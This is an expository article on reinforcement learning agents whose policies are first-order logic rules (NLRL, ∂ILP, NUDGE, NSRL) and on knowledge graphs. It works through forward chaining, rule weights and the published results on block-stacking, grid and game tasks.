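# Reinforcement learning policies written in first-order logic, and explanations of agent decisions from knowledge graphs

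## Background on agents, logical rules and knowledge graphs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Most agents today choose their actions with a neural network, which consists of numbers that don't show a person why an action was chosen. Some researchers therefore build agents that people can inspect. Some of these agents choose actions using a set of logical rules, and others store information about the world in a knowledge graph, a collection of short factual statements that a person can read and check.

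*Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) traces the use of logic in reinforcement learning to 2001, when Sašo Džeroski and colleagues proposed "relational reinforcement learning". The approach is still uncommon. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and listed 54 works in which the agent learns a policy in a form that a person can read, and 12 of those works use rules.

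### An agent in a small game

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) built GetOut, a simple video game, to test a logic-based agent named NUDGE in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*. The player's character must fetch a key and then reach a door, while a moving enemy gets in the way. The four actions are left, right, jump and idle.

At each time step the agent receives a state, which describes the current situation. In this game, the state gives the positions of the key, the door and the enemy, and whether the character has the key. The agent responds with an action. The environment, here the game program, then returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The policy is the function that maps the current state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

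Designers choose the rewards. In the block-stacking tasks of Jiang and Luo, the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.02 at every step before that, so finishing on the fifth step earns 0.92 in total and finishing on the tenth earns 0.82. The agent should maximise this running total, the return, and not the next reward alone. Most methods also discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

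$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A worked example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, sets γ to 0.99, the same value as in the GetOut experiments. A final reward of 1 is then discounted to 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and to 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, which slightly favors reaching it in fewer steps.

Policy-gradient training lets the agent play and then shifts the policy's adjustable numbers, its parameters, so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. Returns vary a lot from one run to the next, so these shifts are noisy and learning can be slow. Actor-critic training reduces the noise with a second learned function, the critic, which estimates the return to expect from each state. It moves the policy (the actor) according to how much better or worse things went than the critic's estimate. For a single step,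 that difference is

$$\delta = r_t + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$$

where v is the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic puts the present state at 10 and the next one at 12, and the step brings no reward. Then δ is 0.99 × 12 − 10 = 1.88, and the training makes the action more probable in that state.

All this requires a policy whose output changes smoothly with its parameters. A rule that either holds or fails has no value that can be adjusted gradually, so the trainable logic agents attach a learned weight to each rule.

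### States as lists of objects

A game screen is a grid of pixels. The standard input for a neural network playing Atari games is the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, which gives about 28,000 brightness values in total. A rule about keys and doors can't be applied directly to these values because it refers to objects. Most logic agents therefore use an object-centric state, which is a list of the objects on the screen and their properties.

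*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) supplies such lists for more than 40 Atari games. Each entry gives an object's category, position, width, height and colour. The software can filter the image by colour, which works because Atari programmers had few colours available, or decode the 128 bytes of the game's memory, which is about 50 times faster. Over seven games, lists from memory agreed closely with lists from the image, with an average F1 score of 93.9 out of 100. This score penalises both missed objects and false detections. Two neural networks that must discover the objects averaged 77.3 and 31.5. So finding objects is still the hard part, and the logic agents in these experiments mostly skip it, because NUDGE played its Atari games on lists from OCAtari and GetOut supplies its own.

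Such a list apparently contains enough information for many games. In the eight games of the *OCAtari* test, ordinary neural agents that received only object positions from the last two frames did at least as well as agents trained on pixels. But the library counts only small things the player can interact with as objects, so it treats the walls in *Pong* and the maze in *Ms. Pac-Man* as background. An agent can learn the fixed walls of *Pong* through practice, but the maze is harder to do without, and no rule can refer to something that is missing from the list.

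Suppose the list for one moment of GetOut is this, with made-up positions:

| Object | Category | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| obj1 | agent | 20 |
| obj2 | key | 60 |
| obj3 | door | 110 |
| obj4 | enemy | 85 |

### Facts, rules and forward chaining

First-order logic is a notation for statements about objects and their relations. Its parts, as the logic-based agents use them, are few.

A predicate is a named property or relation, such as `closeby` or `on_right`. A constant names one particular thing, such as `obj1`, or a category, such as `key`. A variable, such as `O1`, can stand for any object. Logic programmers start variables with a capital letter and constants with a lowercase one. An atom is a predicate applied to constants or variables, and an atom with no variables is a fact. For example, `on_right(obj2, obj1)` is the fact that the key is to the right of the agent. The order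 matters, because `on_right(obj1, obj2)` would put the agent to the right of the key.

A small function for each predicate turns the object list into facts. The function for `closeby` uses the distance between two objects. In NUDGE, it returns the fact's valuation, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how true the fact is. With valuations rounded to true or false, the table above gives four `type` facts, such as `type(obj2, key)`, and six `on_right` facts. It gives no `has_key` fact because the agent has not reached the key, and no `closeby` fact if 25 units is too far to count as close.

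A rule connects facts to an action. Delfosse and colleagues give this one for GetOut, apart from a small index on the action's name:

```
right(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, key), ¬has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1).
```

The part before `:-` is the head and the part after it is the body. The sign `:-` stands for "if", each comma for "and", and `¬` for "not". The rule applies to any O1 and O2 where O1 is the agent, O2 is a key, O1 does not have the key and O2 is to the right of O1. In other words, the agent goes right if it does not have the key and the key is to its right. The index distinguishes different reasons for the same movement, because the agent also needs a rule for going right to reach the door once it has the key.

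The "not" condition is met only because the list of facts does not include the agent having a key. Logic programs usually treat anything not known to be true as false, which Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, call the closed-world assumption. Many systems ban "not" from rules altogether. The rules that NUDGE learned for GetOut use a separate predicate, `not_have_key`. Jiang and Luo's notation also lacks negation, so they had to give their block-stacking agent a ready-made predicate for "this block is on top", because it could not define the term as "no other block is on this one".

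Forward chaining applies a rule to facts by trying every way of putting objects in place of the rule's variables. Four objects can fill two variables in 12 ways if the two objects must differ. Eleven of these fail. For example, if `O2` is the door, the body requires `type(obj3, key)`, which is not among the facts. The twelfth puts `obj1` for `O1` and `obj2` for `O2`, which makes the whole body true, so the procedure adds the head, `right(agent)`, to the facts.

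It then starts again with the enlarged set, because a new fact may satisfy the body of another rule. For example, if one rule derives `in_danger(agent)` when an enemy is close, and another derives `jump(agent)` from `in_danger(agent)`, the first round adds `in_danger(agent)` and the second adds `jump(agent)`. The procedure stops when a round adds nothing. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, illustrate this with a ring of three one-way links, from a to b, b to c and c to a, and two rules that define which points are connected. Each of the first three rounds adds three connections. By then every point is connected to every point, including itself, so the fourth round adds nothing.

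### One rule for any number of objects

An if-then rule does not need first-order logic. A programmer could describe GetOut with a fixed row of features (key position, door position, enemy position) and write "if the enemy is less than 10 units away, jump". If a second enemy appears, the row has no column for it, and the rule refers only to the first. The programmer must add a column and a rule for each additional enemy.

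With variables, one rule is enough:

```
jump(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, enemy), closeby(O1, O2).
```

`O2` can stand for any enemy on the list. Delfosse and colleagues tested this by moving agents trained on GetOut, with their rules unchanged, into a larger version with five enemies. The agents scored lower because five enemies are much harder to avoid than one, but the old rule applied to every enemy from the first step. The extra enemies do increase the computation. With eight objects (an agent, a key, a door and five enemies), two variables can take 56 combinations of objects instead of 12.

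Variables also tie one object to another. In DoorKey, a grid game with coloured keys and doors, the rules in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) include one that Hazra and De Raedt published in 2023:

```
pickup(X) :- key(X), sameColor(X, Y), door(Y), notCarrying.
```

A first-order rule for an agent might be "pick up key X if it has the same colour as some door Y and your hands are free". No specific colour appears in the rule, so it also works for colours that never came up in training, provided the agent can tell whether two colours match. A table of fixed features would need a column for each pairing of key and door. In an extreme example from Cropper and Dumančić, one short rule defines addition for all whole numbers, while a table restricted to n numbers needs n³ features to represent it, or 1,000 for n = 10.

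Rules with variables still need predicates, and in most of these systems a person decides which relations are worth naming, such as closeness, colour and having the key. For the Atari game *Kangaroo*, *GRAIL* (2026) still divides the vocabulary as NUDGE did, into action predicates such as `go_right` and `jump` and state predicates such as `left_of` and `closeby`.

### The same scene as a knowledge graph

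A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Four triples cover part of the GetOut scene:

```
(obj1, type, agent)
(obj2, type, key)
(obj2, on_right, obj1)
(obj3, on_right, obj2)
```

In a drawing of a knowledge graph, each subject and object is a point, or node, and each relation is an arrow, or edge, between two nodes. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines the term similarly, with nodes representing entities of interest and edges representing relations between them.

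A triple translates directly into logic as a fact whose predicate takes two arguments, so `(obj2, on_right, obj1)` and `on_right(obj2, obj1)` carry the same information. A predicate with one argument needs a small change. For example, once the agent picks up the key, `has_key(obj1)` can become `(obj1, has, obj2)`. A relation with three arguments, such as the enemy standing between the agent and the door, fits only indirectly, according to W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), the Web standard for triples. The usual solution is to add a node for the arrangement itself, with one arrow each to the enemy, the agent and the door.

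Rules do not fit into triples. Hogan and colleagues distinguish simple statements, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile", which edges can hold, from general ones, such as "all capitals are cities", which require rules or something equally expressive on top of the graph. A graph of GetOut therefore records where the key is, but does not by itself contain a policy for acting on that information.

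Missing triples make the earlier problem with "not" worse. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) contrasts the closed-world reading, on which a missing triple is false, with the open-world reading, on which it is unknown. The review prefers the more cautious open-world reading for large public graphs because they can be very incomplete. Freebase, a general-purpose graph that volunteers helped to build, lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it. The closed-world reading is safe in GetOut because the agent receives complete information about the game. In DoorKey the agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of cells, so a door missing from its graph may be out of view.

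### Two questions about such an agent

If the enemy comes close while the key is still to the right, both rules apply. Forward chaining then derives both `right(agent)` and `jump(agent)`, and plain logic has no way to rank them. NUDGE chooses between them numerically, using the valuations of the facts and the learned weights of the rules. If the agent jumps, a person who has read both rules still can't tell from them how much the enemy's distance affected the choice, or whether the agent would have jumped if the enemy had been a little further away.

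One can ask whether people can read what an agent does, and whether they can tell which inputs produced a given action. Saulières also separates explanations of a policy from explanations of a single action, but puts rule-based agents in the first group, arguing that a readable policy already explains each action. Delfosse and colleagues disagree. They call a policy interpretable if people can read it, and an agent explainable only if it can also report how much each input mattered to a given decision.

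## Policies written as first-order rules

A first-order policy chooses actions by applying logical rules to facts about the state. Jiang and Luo write such a policy as three functions, each applied to the output of the one before:

$$\pi(s) = p_A\big(f_\theta(p_S(s))\big)$$

The state encoder $p_S$ turns the state $s$ into a set of facts. The deduction function $f_\theta$ derives more facts from them, and its parameters θ determine the rule weights. The action decoder $p_A$ turns the valuations of the action facts, such as `move(c, b)`, into probabilities over actions. Jiang and Luo wrote the encoder and the decoder by hand, so training changes only the rule weights. Their critic is a small neural network, but it is used only for training, not for choosing actions.

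### From relational learning to trainable rules

Relational reinforcement learning, which dates from 2001, described states and actions in terms of objects and their relations. Its agents learned to arrange blocks without knowing in advance what each action would do, and could reuse what they learned on new goals and harder problems. But Jiang and Luo point out that these methods scaled poorly and relied on operations without gradients, so they couldn't easily benefit from advances in deep learning. Most also expressed the whole policy as a single rule and needed a person to supply helper predicates, such as one for counting blocks.

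The method for training rules with gradients came from inductive logic programming (ILP), which looks for rules that explain examples. An ILP task consists of background facts, positive examples that the rules must derive and negative examples that they must not. If the task is to learn "even number", the background facts could be `zero(0)`, `succ(0, 1)`, `succ(1, 2)` and so on up to 10, where `succ` links each number to the next. The positive examples are the even numbers up to 10 and the negative ones are the odd numbers.

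Evans and Grefenstette built a differentiable version called ∂ILP. One program it found for this task is the following, with the learned predicate written as `even`:

```
even(X) :- zero(X).
even(X) :- even(Y), pred(Y, X).
pred(X, Y) :- succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y).
```

The predicate `pred`, which holds when Y is two more than X, is an invented predicate, meaning that ∂ILP defined it itself as an intermediate step. The learned program works for numbers of any size, although training only used numbers up to 10.

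Traditional ILP requires rules that fit every example, so one wrong label can rule out the intended program. ∂ILP instead reduces the total error, so it can leave a few examples unexplained. When Evans and Grefenstette deliberately mislabelled 10% of the examples, the mean squared error stayed below 0.01 on five of six tasks. But gradient training can get stuck. They ran each of 20 tasks from 200 random starting points, and ∂ILP solved 11 of them in every run. It found a correct program for the even numbers in 48.5% of runs and one for the multiples of three in only 10%. They suggest running ∂ILP many times and keeping the program with the lowest training error.

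These tasks have known correct answers, but a reinforcement learning agent gets only rewards and is never told that `move(c, b)` was the correct move. Jiang and Luo's system, Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning (NLRL), uses a modified ∂ILP as the policy and trains its rule weights by policy gradient.

### From the state to an action, step by step

Suppose block b stands on block a, and blocks a and c stand on the floor. The encoder gives six facts:

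```
on(a, floor)   on(b, a)   on(c, floor)
top(b)         top(c)     isFloor(floor)
```

NLRL stores them in a valuation vector, which has one entry for every fact the vocabulary can express. There are four objects, the three blocks and the floor, so each one-argument predicate has four possible facts and each two-argument predicate has 16. The stacking vocabulary has four predicates of each kind (four of the eight are invented), so the vector has 80 entries. Six start at 1 and the other 74 at 0.

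The candidate rules come from templates, which set how many arguments the head has, how many extra variables the body may use, and whether the body may contain invented predicates. The template for `move` in the stacking task is (2, 1, True): two arguments, one extra variable, and invented predicates allowed. The program generates every rule of that shape with two atoms in the body, and drops useless ones, such as rules whose head also appears in the body. Jiang and Luo used the same templates for the invented predicates in all their tasks, but chose the action template separately for each task by trying the possibilities.

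Each template creates a slot, and the candidates for that slot compete. Training gives candidate j in slot n a free number θ, and the softmax function turns these numbers into rule weights that are positive and add up to 1:

$$w_{n,j} = \frac{e^{\theta_{n,j}}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_{n,k}}}$$

At the start of training, a slot is a blend of many rules. It becomes one readable rule only if one weight gets close to 1.

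NLRL applies a candidate rule using Evans and Grefenstette's procedure, which multiplies the valuations of the two atoms in the body. If several choices of objects lead to the same head, it keeps the largest product. Taking the minimum of the two valuations would also be a reasonable way to compute "and", but a small change in the larger valuation would then have no effect on the result and provide no training signal. Multiplication succeeded more often than the minimum on ten of the 20 ILP tasks and equally often on nine. On the remaining task, multiples of five, the minimum succeeded in 35% of runs and multiplication in 14%.

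Next, NLRL combines the conclusions. Two slots may support the same fact, and ordinary addition could push its valuation above 1. NLRL uses the probabilistic sum:

$$a \oplus b = a + b - ab$$

For example, 0.6 and 0.5 combine to 0.8. One round of deduction on a valuation vector e is then

$$g_\theta(e) = \Big(\bigoplus_n \sum_j w_{n,j}\, h_{n,j}(e)\Big) + e_0$$

where $h_{n,j}(e)$ contains the conclusions of one candidate rule and $e_0$ is the vector of starting facts. As in ordinary forward chaining, the program repeats this, but for a fixed number of rounds. ∂ILP adds each round's conclusions to the previous valuations, so a fact that it derives at 0.5 in two successive rounds rises to 0.75. NLRL adds them to the starting facts, and repetition alone doesn't make a conclusion stronger.

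The decoder adds up the valuations of all the action facts. If the total σ is at least 1, it divides each valuation by σ. If σ is below 1, it keeps the valuations as they are and spreads the missing amount evenly over all actions:

$$p_A(a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{l(a)}{\sigma}, & \sigma \ge 1 \\[2mm] l(a) + \dfrac{1-\sigma}{|A|}, & \sigma < 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $l(a)$ is the valuation of action a and $|A|$ is the number of actions.

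Always dividing valuations by their total, though simpler, would let the agent play well with rule weights near zero, so training would do little to push the weights towards a clear rule. Jiang and Luo report that this led to "tricky policies" in practice. Suppose the right move has a valuation of 0.02, one wrong move has 0.001 and the other 14 have 0. Division gives the right move a probability of 95%, while Jiang and Luo's decoder gives it only 8%. With their decoder, the agent therefore has to raise the weights of good rules towards 1 to play reliably. Readable rules thus depend partly on a choice in the decoder, which contains no logic.

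### The learned rules for stacking

In the task called STACK, the agent must pile four separate blocks into one column. NLRL learned these rules, with their weights in front:

```
0.964  pred1(X, Y) :- on(X, Z), top(Y).
0.970  pred2(X)    :- on(X, Y), isFloor(Y).
0.960  pred3(X)    :- on(X, Y), pred1(Y, X).
0.923  pred4(X, Y) :- pred2(X), pred1(Y, X).
0.903  move(X, Y)  :- pred3(Y), pred4(X, Y).
```

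When b is on a and c is on the floor, `pred3` holds only for b, because b is the only top block that stands on another block. `pred4(X, Y)` requires X to be a top block on the floor, and only c qualifies. The rules therefore support only one action, `move(c, b)`.

Multiplying the printed weights shows how strongly they support it. Jiang and Luo don't report this calculation, and it assumes that the candidates missing from their list add nothing:

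| Fact | Calculation | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| `pred1(a, b)`, `pred1(b, c)` | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| `pred2(c)` | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| `pred3(b)` | 0.960 × 0.964 | 0.925 |
| `pred4(c, b)` | 0.923 × 0.970 × 0.964 | 0.863 |
| `move(c, b)` | 0.903 × 0.925 × 0.863 | 0.72 |

Every weight is above 0.9, but the conclusion's value is only about 0.72 because the uncertainty accumulates along the chain. The decoder spreads the remaining 0.28 over the 16 possible actions, which brings the probability of `move(c, b)` to about 0.74. Most of the other actions, such as moving the floor, are invalid and only waste a step.

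Jiang and Luo noticed a flaw in these rules. If all the blocks are on the floor, as they are at the start of every training game of STACK, no block satisfies `pred3` and the agent has to move at random. Twelve of the 25 actions in the four-block task put one block on another, so the agent needs about two attempts to make its first useful move. The agent then follows the rules, although the last move again has a probability of only about 0.73. By the same calculation, the agent should need about 4.6 steps on average, while a perfect player needs three. Each extra step reduces the return by 0.02, so the agent's average return should be about 0.91, compared with the optimum of 0.940. This agrees with the 0.910 that Jiang and Luo measured.

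The printed rules thus account well for the agent's behavior from the training start. They are less accurate for a start with two columns of two blocks, where no loose block is on the floor and the agent must again move at random. The calculated return is about 0.84, but the measured return was 0.897. Candidates too weak to appear in the printed list may have raised it.

### A grid with a cliff

The second environment is a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the squares between them are a cliff. Falling off costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 1. The learned rules include these:

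```
0.990  right() :- current(X, Y), succ(Z, Y).
0.561  down()  :- pred(X), last(X).
0.411  down()  :- current(X, Y), last(X).
0.988  pred(X) :- zero(Y), current(X, Z).
0.653  left()  :- current(X, Y), succ(X, X).
0.982  up()    :- current(X, Y), zero(Y).
```

The agent goes up from the bottom row, right whenever it is above that row, and down when it is in the last column. The two `down` rules are equivalent. The condition `zero(Y)` in the definition of `pred` always holds, because some number is always zero, so `pred(X)` just means the agent is in column X.

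The `left` rule has a weight of 0.653 but can never fire, since no number is its own successor. This is how the agent learned not to go left. A high weight therefore doesn't mean that a rule influences the agent's decisions.

Jiang and Luo found a flaw here too. In the last column, above the bottom row, the rules for `right` and `down` both apply. The printed weights give `right` a valuation of 0.99 and `down` about 0.97, so the agent walks into the wall about half the time. From the normal start, it has to go down only once in that column and loses about one step, which fits its return of 0.862, compared with an optimum of 0.880. From the top left corner, it has to go down four times. The same calculation predicts a return of about 0.76, and the measured return was 0.749.

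### Tests on changed and larger problems

Jiang and Luo compared NLRL with a neural network that had two hidden layers. They trained each agent on one starting position per task and then tested it on other positions and larger problems. Besides STACK, the block tasks were UNSTACK, in which the agent spreads a column of blocks on the floor, and ON, in which it must put one particular block on another. In the windy version of the cliff task, the agent had a 10% chance at each step of moving down whatever it chose. The average returns over 500 games include these:

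| Task | Test | NLRL | Neural network | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSTACK | training start | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| UNSTACK | seven blocks | 0.868 | -0.980 | 0.880 |
| STACK | training start | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| STACK | seven blocks | 0.828 | -0.980 | 0.880 |
| ON | training start | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| ON | seven blocks | 0.844 | -0.980 | 0.860 |
| Cliff | training start | 0.862 | 0.877 | 0.880 |
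| Cliff | seven by seven | 0.824 | -1.122 | 0.840 |
| Windy cliff | training start | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| Windy cliff | top left start | 0.726 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| Windy cliff | centre start | 0.672 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| Windy cliff | six by six | 0.345 | -1.110 | 0.748 |
| Windy cliff | seven by seven | 0.506 | -1.161 | 0.716 |

With seven blocks in UNSTACK, NLRL fell 0.012 short of the optimum, or a little over half a step per game. The neural network scored -0.980 in every game, which means it never finished within the time limit. Swapping just the top two blocks of the training column lowered its average to -0.940, below the -0.827 of an agent that moved at random.

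NLRL's results are much weaker with wind. It did far better than the network on the larger grids, but on the six-by-six grid it got less than half of the optimal return. On the original grid, the network did better than NLRL from all three new starting positions and came close to the optimum. Perhaps gusts had already moved the agent to many different squares during training, so those positions were less unfamiliar. If so, the network failed on the calm grid partly because its training covered too few squares, as well as because it lacked logic.

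In Jiang and Luo's test, the plain neural network's input had a separate place for each labelled block. The places for blocks e, f and g were always empty during training, so the network could not learn what to do with them. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the block tests with more varied training, picking the four blocks at random from the seven labels. A plain neural network then scored 0.762 on UNSTACK with seven blocks, compared with 0.855 for NLRL.

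More variety did not close the gap on every task. The network still scored -0.980 on STACK with five or six blocks, and on ON with six or seven. NLRL stayed above 0.79 in every test that Ma and colleagues ran. Rules with variables seem to carry over to larger problems better than these small networks do, but the original paper's most striking comparison, UNSTACK with seven blocks, exaggerates the difference.

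### Reading invented predicates

The name `pred1` is uninformative, and its definition helps little. `pred1(X, Y)` holds when X is any block and Y is any top block, even if the two are unrelated. Jiang and Luo write that `pred1` has no meaningful interpretation. They were able to interpret `pred2` as a block directly on the floor and `pred3` as the top block of a column at least two blocks high.

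The limit of two atoms per body explains why something like `pred1` is useful. To define `pred3`, a rule has to check that X is on Y, that Y is itself a block and that X is on top, which takes three atoms. `pred1` packs the last two into one. A reader can undo this by replacing each invented predicate with its definition. After removing duplicates, the five STACK rules become one:

```
move(X, Y) :- top(X), on(X, F), isFloor(F),
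              top(Y), on(Y, W), on(W, V).
```

The agent moves a loose block from the floor to the top of a column that has at least two blocks. All the predicates in this version have a known meaning. But the substitution works only if no invented predicate refers to itself. The program for even numbers cannot be fully expanded this way, because `even` appears in its own definition.

Equally correct solutions to the same task can also differ in readability. Evans and Grefenstette trained ∂ILP to compare two pictures of digits and decide whether the left number was smaller. In one solution, an invented predicate was recognisably "less than". In another, the invented predicate was true of pairs of neighbouring numbers, starting from the left number and continuing upwards, and the program checked whether the right number appeared in this sequence. Nothing in the training favours the solution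 that people find easier to read. Evans and Grefenstette accept that large programs with many invented predicates are less readable, but they argue that even these are easier to understand than a large array of numbers.

### The growing number of candidates

Templates produce many candidate rules even for tiny problems. Evans and Grefenstette give an example with one known binary predicate, `p`, and one binary predicate to learn, `q`. A template that allowed no extra variables and only `p` in the rule body left 8 candidates after useless ones were removed. A second template, which allowed one extra variable and required `q` in the body, left 58.

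The number of possible rule bodies rises quickly with the vocabulary. With three variables, one binary predicate can form nine different atoms, which make 45 possible two-atom bodies. Ten binary predicates can form 90 atoms, which make 4,095 two-atom bodies or 125,580 three-atom bodies. Designers can avoid long bodies by adding invented predicates, but these also enlarge the vocabulary and make the rules harder to read.

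∂ILP multiplies the problem by giving a weight to each pair of rules that could together define a predicate. In the small example this means 8 × 58 = 464 weights. Evans and Grefenstette estimate the main memory use as

$$2ntK + 3n|C|K, \qquad n \le |P|\,|C|^2 + 1$$

numbers, where K is the count of rule pairs, t the number of rounds, |C| the number of objects and |P| the number of predicates. With four objects and three rounds, the example needs about 276,000 numbers. With 40 objects it needs about 187 million. Ten times as many objects take almost 700 times as much memory, although the rules themselves don't change. Because of this, ∂ILP allows predicates with at most two arguments, and its authors tested it only on small datasets.

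NLRL gives each rule its own weight, so the same example needs 66 weights instead of 464. Evans and Grefenstette had tried this first but gave it up because training got stuck on harder tasks. When two rules defined the same predicate, their version kept only the larger conclusion. NLRL combines the two with the probabilistic sum, which may be why individual weights worked better there. All of Jiang and Luo's experiments fitted into 10 gigabytes of memory, which is still a lot for a world with a handful of blocks.

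Ma and colleagues avoided listing the candidates altogether. Their system, NSRL, represents each relation as a table of zeros and ones that shows which objects it links, and it follows a chain of relations by multiplying the tables. A neural network chooses which relation to follow at each of up to four steps. In the block tasks, NSRL used 2.7 gigabytes and 1.2 hours of computing, while NLRL used 7.3 gigabytes and 5.4 hours. The two systems earned similar returns. With seven blocks, NSRL scored 0.826 on STACK and 0.798 on ON, while NLRL scored 0.791 and 0.839.

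It also completed the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must fetch a key and open a door. The rules only chose which of six named places to go to next, and a neural network handled the movements. The experiment also assumed a perfect detector that reported which facts were true.

NSRL's rules are also less reliable as a description of the agent. They can only be chains, such as "X is on Y, Y is on Z". Ma and colleagues hand-picked readable rules from those with the highest scores, and they acknowledge that the extracted rules are not always true. One rule for moving a block omits the condition that nothing is on top of it. The rules are also only part of the policy, because another neural network turns the result of the reasoning into the value of each action. NLRL has no such network between its rules and its actions.

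A system can also avoid restrictive templates by learning the contents of each rule directly. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) describes one such system, dNL-ILP, which builds its rules inside a recurrent neural network instead of searching through a prepared list.

In *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one model on a series of related tasks and let each new task reuse the predicates formed on earlier ones. For example, a model that has already learned which nodes of a graph are next to a red node can use that predicate when learning to find nodes with several red neighbours. Reusing predicates clearly sped up training on every task after the first in tasks about trees and graphs, where the model learned from labelled examples.

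For reinforcement learning, He and colleagues used a version of the block world with six blocks and up to 84 actions. The agent received 100 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 at each step. Reusing predicates made no difference on the first three of five tasks. On the last two, harder tasks, the agent that reused them learned much faster, while agents trained on a single task sometimes never found the best policy.

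When He and colleagues let these agents explore on their own, the agents reached the goal too rarely to learn anything useful. The researchers therefore collected 50,000 moves per task in advance, using a mix of random moves and the best moves found by a planning program. The underlying model, the Neural Logic Machine, is a neural network whose layers imitate logical deduction. It can handle more objects than ∂ILP, but people can't extract its rules, so it loses the readability that was the reason for using logic.

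For problems small enough to list every candidate rule, Jiang and Luo's agent remains the clearer example of a policy that people can read in full. Delfosse and colleagues also keep the rules readable, but handle larger vocabularies by using a trained neural policy to guide the search, which shortens the list of candidates.

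## Finding rules with a neural network or a language model

A neural policy that already plays well can narrow the search for rules, because a good rule should usually select the same action as the network. A language model can instead write a handful of rules without a search. Both methods leave a person with fewer rules to read, but those rules may account for less of what the agent does.

### Growing rules that agree with a trained network

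NUDGE, the agent that Delfosse and colleagues built for GetOut and similar games, starts from a very short rule for each action, such as this one:

```
jump(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, enemy).
```

The rule recommends jumping whenever an enemy exists, so it applies all the time. The search makes new versions of it, each with one more atom in the body, such as `closeby(O1, O2)`. It scores these versions, keeps the best k, and extends those in the next round. The designers write a list that limits which atoms the search can add. In GetOut, a body may contain `type` twice and each of the other five predicates once.

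The score measures how well a rule agrees with the trained network. For each state in a stored set X, the program compares the network's action probabilities, $\pi_\theta(s)$, with those of a policy that contains only the rule R, written $\pi_R(s)$. It multiplies the two probabilities of each action, adds up the products over all actions and states, and divides by a normalising term:

$$\text{eval}(R) = \frac{1}{N(R)} \sum_{s \in X} \pi_\theta(s)^\top \pi_R(s)$$

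N(R) is how true the rule's body is, summed over all states and all ways of filling its variables. Short rules have a large N(R) because their bodies are true in many states, and this lowers their scores.

Suppose the set holds two states. In the first, the enemy is close and the network jumps with probability 0.9. In the second, the enemy is far away and the network goes right with probability 0.9. The short rule recommends jumping in both states. The longer rule, which includes `closeby`, recommends jumping in the first and gives all four actions the same probability in the second. If the remaining probability is spread evenly, the sums are similar, at 0.63 for the short rule and 0.70 for the longer one. Most of the longer rule's advantage comes from the normalising term. N is 2 for the short rule and 1 for the longer one, so the final scores are 0.32 and 0.70.

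Under the printed formula, a rule whose body is almost never true can get a very large score. It still collects 0.25 per state, because equal probabilities match anything to some degree, and its N is close to zero. GetOut's list of atoms would even allow a body that requires both having and not having the key. None of the published rules are like this, so the software presumably excludes such rules.

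The search also depends on which actions the network took in the stored states. If the network never took an action, all rules for that action get the same score and the search is random.

After the search, NUDGE trains the rule weights on the game's rewards rather than the network's choices, so the final agent is not simply a copy of the network that guided the search. As in Jiang and Luo's system, candidate rules compete for slots, but in NUDGE all the slots draw on the same list. NUDGE uses actor-critic training, with the rules as the actor and a neural network as the critic.

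Guidance reduced the number of candidate rules and improved scores. Keeping only the best rule at each step left 6 candidates in 3Fishes, where the player's fish eats a smaller fish and avoids a bigger one, and 8 in Loot, where the player collects keys and opens chests. Without guidance there were 30 and 40, but the unguided agents scored lower than the guided ones in both games and in GetOut. They also scored lower than a neural agent trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method that keeps each update small.

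### Scores in changed games

Delfosse and colleagues then changed the games. They did no further training for GetOut+, Loot-C or 3Fishes-C. Loot-Hard is a separate, longer task on which they trained both kinds of agent. These are the average returns:

| Game | What is different | Random | Neural PPO | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut+ | larger world, five enemies | -22.5 | -20.88 | 3.60 |
| Loot-C | chests in other colours | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |
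| 3Fishes-C | colour, not size, shows which fish to eat | -0.64 | -0.37 | 3.26 |
| Loot-Hard | the player must also reach an exit | 1.2 | 8.4 | 9.2 |

The results for GetOut+ and Loot-C are the strongest. The neural agent did little better than random play in both, while NUDGE's score in Loot-C was almost the same as its 5.66 in the original game. NUDGE's score probably changed little because none of the printed rules for Loot mentions colour.

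For 3Fishes-C, a person edited NUDGE's rules, replacing the atom for "is bigger" with one for "same colour". No one adjusted the neural agent, and nothing in its training had linked colour to danger. The comparison shows that people can repair a rule-based policy by changing one atom, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the policy adapts by itself. The new game is also easier in one respect, because a small red fish is easier to dodge than a big one.

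The paper describes the Loot-Hard result as dominance, but the gap of 0.8 is smaller than the spread between runs, which was 2.0 for NUDGE and 3.2 for PPO. The two agents are about equally good on this task.

NUDGE also played two Atari games, scoring higher than a standard neural agent in *Asterix* and about the same in *Freeway*. Experts supplied the rules for both games, so these results don't test its search for rules.

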